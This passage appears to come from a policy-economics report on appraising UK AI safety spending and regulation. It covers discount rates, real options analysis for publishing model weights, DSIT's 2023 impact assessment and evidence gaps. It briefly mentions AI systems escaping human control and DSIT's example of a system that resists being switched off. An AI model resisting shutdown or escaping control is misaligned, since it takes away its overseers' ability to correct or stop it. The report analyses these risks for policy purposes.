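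Freeman and Groom would drop the standard rates altogether for effects more than 125 years away and for the largest and most complex projects, which they call transformational. They recommend explicit welfare analysis instead, in which analysts estimate how people's wellbeing would develop with and without the project. They note that transformational projects may change the economy's growth rate, which a standard discount rate takes as given. The actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, commented on the review in *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, which lists technological innovation among the changes that can reshape society for decades. A £100m-a-year testing programme is probably too small to count as transformational, but a law that determined whether companies could build the most powerful AI systems might well count.

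The Treasury announced the cut to 3% on 4 September, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and published its full response on 28 October, the day of the Budget. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The 1.5% rate was a separate recommendation, and accepting the 3% rate doesn't commit the Treasury to it, so departments should treat it as the reviewers' proposal unless the guidance in force includes it. The start date also needs checking, because EconoTimes (2026), in *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, noted that the Treasury updated its discounting guidance the same day it published the response, with a notice that didn't describe the changes.

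### How much the new rates matter

The schedules differ enormously for the distant future and very little for the next few years. This is the present value of a £1bn benefit, depending on when it arrives:

| Schedule | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, standard | £842m | £709m | £356m | £51m |
| February 2026, life and health | £928m | £862m | £640m | £276m |
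| Review, standard | £863m | £744m | £412m | £78m |
| Review, social insurance | £928m | £862m | £640m | £339m |

In year 100, the benefit is worth more than six times as much under the social insurance schedule as under the February standard rates. In year 5, the discount factors are 0.84, 0.86 and 0.93, so the same change adds only about 10%. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has little reason to argue about discounting, because an error in the estimated chance of a disaster could easily be a hundred times larger.

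The second row also weakens the complaint that the Treasury heavily discounts future deaths, because the life and health rate was already low. Freeman and Groom would abolish that separate rate. Officials would discount prevented deaths at the same rate as everything else, but the value of preventing each death would grow over time, perhaps by 2% a year. The testing programme would break even with almost the same cut in the probability of a disaster that kills 690,000 people. The required cut is 0.072 percentage points under the February rates, and would be about 0.070 under the review's standard rate and 0.064 under its social insurance rate.

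### Whether AI safety is social insurance

A department that wanted the 1.5% rate under the review's proposals would have to persuade the Treasury that its project was an exceptional case. It would have a good argument for parts of the testing programme. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon serve the same purpose as pandemic preparedness, and tests for attacks on the power grid resemble the counter-terrorism example. The programme's effect on everyday fraud doesn't qualify, because fraud happens in both good years and bad.

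The case for a lower discount rate is less clear for disasters caused by AI systems that escape human control. Such systems would have to be very capable, and they might make the country much richer before causing a disaster. The benefits of safety work would then come mainly in futures where AI had produced an economic boom. Ordinary projects also tend to bring larger benefits when the economy does well, so this pattern would justify the standard rate or even a higher one.

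Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a disaster cuts incomes by 30%. If incomes were at today's level beforehand, an extra pound after the disaster would be worth about 1.56 times what it is worth now. If AI had first doubled incomes, people would still be 40% richer than today after the disaster, and an extra pound would be worth only about 0.66 times what it is worth now.

Freeman and Groom's wording could support either side. They define social insurance by its high returns in "periods of acute macroeconomic decline", and a 30% fall is a decline wherever it starts. But they justify a lower discount rate for such projects by referring to futures in which society is much poorer than today. This justification should carry more weight than the definition, because it gives the economic reason for the lower rate. On that reading, safety work against a disaster that follows a boom would qualify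 only if the disaster more than wiped out the boom's gains, or if most people had never shared in them.

### Irreversible outcomes

Freeman and Groom think discounting is the wrong tool for irreversible outcomes, such as extinction or "lock-in", where society ends up on a path it can't leave. They recommend real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open until better information arrives. HM Treasury already lists this analysis as an advanced method for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse.

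Suppose ministers can decide whether a company may publish the weights of a new AI model. The weights are the numbers that make the model work, and once people have copied them nobody can take them back. To use invented figures, publication would bring benefits of £2bn, but there is a 5% chance that the model enables attacks costing £30bn. A simple appraisal compares publication with a ban:

publish now: £2bn − (5% × £30bn) = £0.5bn

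A ban is worth nothing, so publication wins. But there is a third option. Ministers could wait a year while testers find out whether the model is dangerous, and allow publication only if it is safe. Suppose the delay reduces the benefits to £1.8bn and the tests cost £0.1bn:

test first: (95% × £1.8bn) − £0.1bn = £1.61bn

Waiting is worth £1.11bn more than publishing now, because it lets ministers avoid the one outcome they couldn't undo. Testing first is worth about £1.33bn even if the tests miss one dangerous model in five.

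The method's weakness is that someone has to supply the 5% probability. With perfect tests, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above about 1.1%, and nobody can measure a probability that small for a kind of attack that has never happened. HM Treasury warns that real options analysis can introduce "spurious accuracy" for this reason. The method can also favour delaying a law if companies would spend heavily to comply and couldn't recover the money after its repeal, and if better evidence about the danger were due within a year.

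## The view that weak evidence calls for restraint, and the record of UK AI appraisals

Some ministers, officials and businesses think the argument for delaying a law applies to AI regulation in general, and that the government should hold back costly rules until there is good evidence that the rules would make people safer.

### The case for waiting

An AI law imposes costs at once, because companies have to read the rules, document their systems and pay for tests whether or not the law prevents any harm. Officials can estimate these costs by multiplying the number of companies by the hours of work each needs and the hourly wage. The benefits depend on a long chain of events that nobody has yet observed in full.

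The UK government took this position in a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2023). Ministers would ask existing regulators to apply a shared set of principles and would not create an AI regulator. Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, called for "a common-sense, outcomes-oriented approach". The accompanying appraisal, DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), was blunter, arguing that "it would not be appropriate to introduce rigid new requirements until" there was a more thorough analysis of AI risks and existing law.

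DSIT gave several reasons for preferring light rules. No country's AI rules were mature enough to have been evaluated. Rigid rules also go out of date. The EU, for example, proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed. Small firms would suffer most. Even under light rules, firms with fewer than 50 staff would pay 70% of the costs to AI businesses, although they earn only about 29% of the sector's revenue.

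Another argument for restraint is that catastrophes make almost any rule easy to justify. If a disaster would kill five in nine UK residents, the £1,033m testing programme breaks even by lowering its probability by one in 77,000, and nobody can check a reduction that small. Officials who propose a law are also as prone to optimism bias as engineers who propose a bridge. Their errors are harder to catch than a bridge's cost overrun, because a year without an AI disaster looks the same whether or not the law prevented one.

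The argument for restraint is weaker if waiting is dangerous. DSIT admitted that laws would lag behind new risks, and that the consequences of delay would probably grow as more people used AI, but it judged the lag acceptable. That is reasonable for harms that the government can correct afterwards, such as bias in a recruitment tool, but not for a disaster it can't undo.

### The 2023 assessment of AI regulation

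DSIT compared three options with business as usual, in which the UK made no changes and the EU adopted its AI Act as drafted in 2021. Under "voluntary principles", existing regulators could follow the principles if they chose. Under "a duty on regulators", they would have to take the principles into account, with support from a central team. Under "a central AI regulator", a new body would enforce mandatory rules modelled on the EU's draft. These are the present values over ten years, in 2019 prices:

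| Option | Costs | Priced benefits | Net present social value | Reduction in AI harms (unpriced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | £203m | £36m | −£168m | Low |
| A duty on regulators | £387m | £36m | −£351m | Medium |
| A central AI regulator | £7,567m | £57m | −£7,510m | High |

The only benefit that DSIT priced was higher profits for AI companies. Experts guessed that a duty on regulators would raise public trust in AI by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Officials multiplied this by the share of perceived risk that regulation affects, a coefficient from a study of online shopping, the AI sector's revenue and a 10% profit margin:

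0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232m × 10% = £2.7m a year

Greater data sharing added another £0.1m. The assessment therefore valued AI regulation mainly as a way to sell more AI.

DSIT did try to put a monetary value on one kind of harm. It suggested that if AI caused 1% of workplace discrimination, and regulation cut that by a tenth, the benefit would be roughly £100m. It left this figure out of the totals, and couldn't tell what period it covered because the original study was no longer online. If the £100m were a yearly benefit, it would be worth about £860m over ten years, more than twice the cost of the duty on regulators.

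DSIT's reasons for acting included existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle any task requiring human-level intelligence), which it listed as an externality. Its example was a system that does not let people turn it off. DSIT called it "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate such systems, but it left catastrophic harm out of its calculations, giving no probability for a disaster and no value for preventing one.

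The break-even formula gives a rough idea of what this omits. Ignoring inflation since 2019, the duty on regulators would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of the 690,000-death disaster by about 0.024 percentage points, or one in 4,100. The central regulator would need to lower it by about 0.52 percentage points, or one in 190. That is a lot to expect from rules that mostly concern recruitment software, exam scoring and similar uses.

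DSIT preferred the duty on regulators, although doing nothing had a net present social value £351m higher. The Green Book allows this if officials think the unpriced benefits are large enough. The same reasoning could have supported the central regulator, whose unpriced benefits DSIT rated highest. To justify choosing it over the duty on regulators, its unpriced benefits would have needed to be about £7.2bn greater over the decade, or roughly £12 a year for each UK resident.

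The costs were also less certain than the case for waiting suggests. DSIT wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside four of its assumptions, including the share of businesses that would change what they did. The central regulator's net cost fell to £4.4bn if fewer businesses acted, and rose to £21.9bn if a third of AI systems counted as high-risk instead of 8%. DSIT concluded that this uncertainty strengthened the case for keeping costs to business low. But on the benefits side, it tested only the assumptions about AI sales, when a balanced test would also have varied the amount of harm prevented.

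Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a study for DCMS, which handled digital policy before DSIT, supports part of DSIT's choice. Frontier Economics estimated that changing existing regulation would reduce AI revenue less than creating a central regulator would. But it warned in the annexes that most such studies concentrate on compliance costs, and that looking only at those costs misses effects such as changes in consumers' trust.

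### The 2026 assessment of copyright and AI

Three years later, the government published an assessment with no priced costs or benefits at all. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares four policies on training AI models with copyright works:

- keep the current law
- require licences, even for models that developers train abroad and sell in the UK
- let developers use any work they can lawfully access
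- let them do so unless the copyright owner opts out

In an earlier consultation, ministers had preferred the opt-out. By March 2026 they had no preferred option, because the evidence and other countries' laws were changing too quickly. They wrote, "We must take the time needed to get this right". Catastrophic risk was outside the assessment's scope.

The method is better than in 2023 in one respect, because officials used two versions of business as usual. In one, developers keep training in permissive countries and few pay for licences. In the other, court rulings and tools that block web crawlers make licensing more common. Letting developers use any work would cost creators more in the second case, because they would have more licensing income to lose. Comparing the two cases shows how much the result depends on the forecast.

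In the assessment, the government used OECD estimates to calculate that AI adoption could add £55bn to £140bn to the UK's yearly output by 2030, and called the figures "highly uncertain". It also put the creative industries' output at £146bn. Neither figure measures the effect of any of the four policies. Only about 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that legal risks over copyright were stopping or delaying their use of AI, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole £140bn as depending on copyright law.

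### The missing business cases

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the closest real equivalent to the testing programme in the running example. Searches found no published business case or value-for-money statement for it, though officials may have written one without publishing it. In the department's accountability statement, DSIT (2026), the permanent secretary accepts personal responsibility to Parliament for value for money, but that doesn't let outsiders check the calculations. MPs have also found it hard to question the Institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked for a meeting in July and been offered a date when its members were unavailable.

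Public computing projects cost far more. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* describes up to £2bn of investment. The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) puts the cost of the next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, at £750m, including contingency and five years of operation. When an MP asked in 2024 what return the government expected from the supercomputer, the minister gave no figure and replied that future decisions would depend on business cases (Clark, 2024, *ICT*). In *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, the UK government later promised to choose a size for the machine that represented value for money.

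Searches found no published business case for the Edinburgh machine or for the AI Research Resource, the government's computing facilities for AI research. Publishing more is possible, since the Met Office (2023) released a summary of the official assessment of its supercomputer programme.

The evidence is better for an older machine. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) estimates that ARCHER2 produced more than £4.2bn of benefits over five years, or £8.30 for every £1 of public funding. According to *ARCHER2 High Performance Computer Evaluation, Nov 2025*, the page for the study published by its funding body, UKRI, the consultants compared the machine with two alternative scenarios. The result is encouraging, but it is an average for one machine and doesn't show what a much larger one would add, or how much AI safety researchers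 would gain from it.

Ministers sometimes offer evaluation as the answer. When asked how the £500m Sovereign AI Fund would give taxpayers value for money, the AI minister pointed to monitoring and evaluation (Narayan, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund*). These can improve the next decision, but the department will have spent much of the money before they produce results.

### Optimism bias in both directions

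Forecasts for research infrastructure have been wrong before. Computer Weekly reported that the National Audit Office had found several UKRI business cases that underestimated complexity and cost. UKRI spent £46m of a £49m budget upgrading a research aircraft, then decommissioned it. A department planning an AI supercomputer could use such cases to set its adjustment for optimism bias.

AI regulation has almost no comparable record. In 2023 DSIT added 10% to the regulators' costs but did not similarly adjust the costs for businesses. The 10% made up about £12m of the £387m cost of the duty on regulators, and about £35m of the £7,567m cost of the central regulator, so it hardly affected the comparison.

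Officials can still learn from similar laws. An earlier appraisal of cyber security regulations assumed that one person at each company would read the new rules. A later review found this too low, so DSIT's AI assessment assumed ten readers at a medium-sized company and 20 at a large one. That change improves the estimate of costs. On benefits, cyber regulation might provide a rough guide to how often inspections lead companies to fix a weakness, but not to how often those fixes prevent a catastrophe.

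Officials should be as sceptical of promised productivity gains as they are of safety benefits. If an AI law delayed 1% of the gains the government hopes for in 2030, the loss that year would be £0.55bn to £1.4bn. If officials halve the estimated safety benefits because nobody has a record of achieving them, they need a reason not to halve this loss too, to between £0.28bn and £0.7bn.

A large markdown could also be wrong. The share of UK firms using AI rose from 16% to 25% in a year, according to the government's copyright assessment, so a cautious forecast of adoption may turn out too low. Optimism bias is an average tendency in past projects, so it can't show how fast a new technology will improve.

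### Forecasting business as usual

If officials assume that AI will improve slowly, they will probably underestimate the danger under business as usual and therefore the benefits of safety measures. DSIT's 2023 assessment allowed for growth in the number of AI systems and businesses, but none of its listed assumptions concerned how capable the systems would become. Capability matters because one model that can design a biological weapon poses a very different risk from ten thousand more customer-service chatbots.

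To take invented numbers, suppose the testing programme would remove 5% of the risk of the 690,000-death disaster. If officials assume slow progress and put that risk at 1% over the decade, the programme is worth about £0.72bn, less than its £1,033m cost. If they assume fast progress and put the risk at 3%, it is worth about £2.15bn, about twice its cost.

Faster progress also makes delay more expensive. If testing delayed useful models and so lost the UK £1.5bn of productivity gains, total costs would rise to about £2.53bn and the programme would fail again. A forecast of slow progress can therefore bias an appraisal for or against a measure, depending on how much the measure delays useful AI. It will usually make cheap testing look worse than it is, and may make long delays look better than they are.

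Officials could borrow the copyright assessment's approach and use at least two forecasts, one with slow progress and one with fast. They would need to change the benefits, the costs and the developers' own safety efforts together between forecasts. Adding a larger risk to an otherwise slow forecast would exaggerate the case for regulation.

### What an AI bill's assessment would need

The government had not introduced a dedicated AI bill by early December 2026. In January, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, ministers told the House of Lords that existing regulators would oversee AI, informed by the AI Security Institute's findings. A peer replied by quoting the Institute's warning that the worst case was "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Ministers have since begun setting up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Computer Weekly reported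 that peers worried the change would slow the Institute.

DSIT's £7.5bn estimate would be a poor guide to the cost of a narrow bill. It was based on rules applying to all 3,269 AI businesses and about 173,000 other businesses that use AI. A bill that covered only the developers of the most powerful models would affect far fewer companies. Many of them also have to follow the EU's rules, so officials should count only the extra work that a British law would require.

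The bill could still have large indirect costs. In the copyright assessment, the government warned that overseas developers might delay releasing their leading models in the UK, or withdraw them, if licences cost too much. An AI bill's assessment would have to estimate how likely developers would be to respond to safety rules in the same way, and how much UK users would lose if they did.

To estimate the benefits, officials would need to estimate the risk under business as usual, how many dangerous abilities compulsory testing would find that developers would otherwise miss, and how often somebody would act on the results. There is little evidence for these estimates. When an MP asked whether current models of frontier AI risk were adequate, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited the Institute's work to make risk evaluation more rigorous. That work might supply some of the missing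 numbers.

The argument for restraint is therefore strongest against broad rules that would cost billions and mostly affect low-risk products. It is much weaker against a bill that requires a few developers to share information and give testers access, because that would cost little and produce some of the evidence that supporters of restraint want.

### Building the missing evidence

Waiting is useful only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. The Magenta Book divides evaluation into three parts: how well a policy was delivered, what difference it made, and whether it was worth the money. It recommends planning the evaluation while designing the policy, because officials often need data from before the policy began.

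The manual's companion guidance on AI mainly concerns AI tools, such as an assistant that helps staff process benefit claims. Officials can give such a tool to some offices first and compare them with the rest. This could test promised productivity gains directly and replace guesses about optimism bias with a record of actual forecasting errors.

A safety law is harder to test this way, because nobody can run a trial that compares the number of disasters in the same country with and without the law. For such policies, the Magenta Book suggests theory-based methods, which check each link in the theory of change separately. Evaluators of the testing programme could record what developers had found before the government's testers started work, what else the testers found, and whether the developers fixed it. Within a year or two, they might have data to replace the guesses of a 30% chance that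 testers find something new and a 50% chance that somebody acts on it. They could learn something about whether the safeguards work by paying experts to try to break them, but the probability of the disaster itself would remain a judgement.

Even simple data is missing. In 2023, DSIT proposed tracking the share of UK citizens harmed by AI and how serious they thought the harm was, but it entered "NA" for the current figure.
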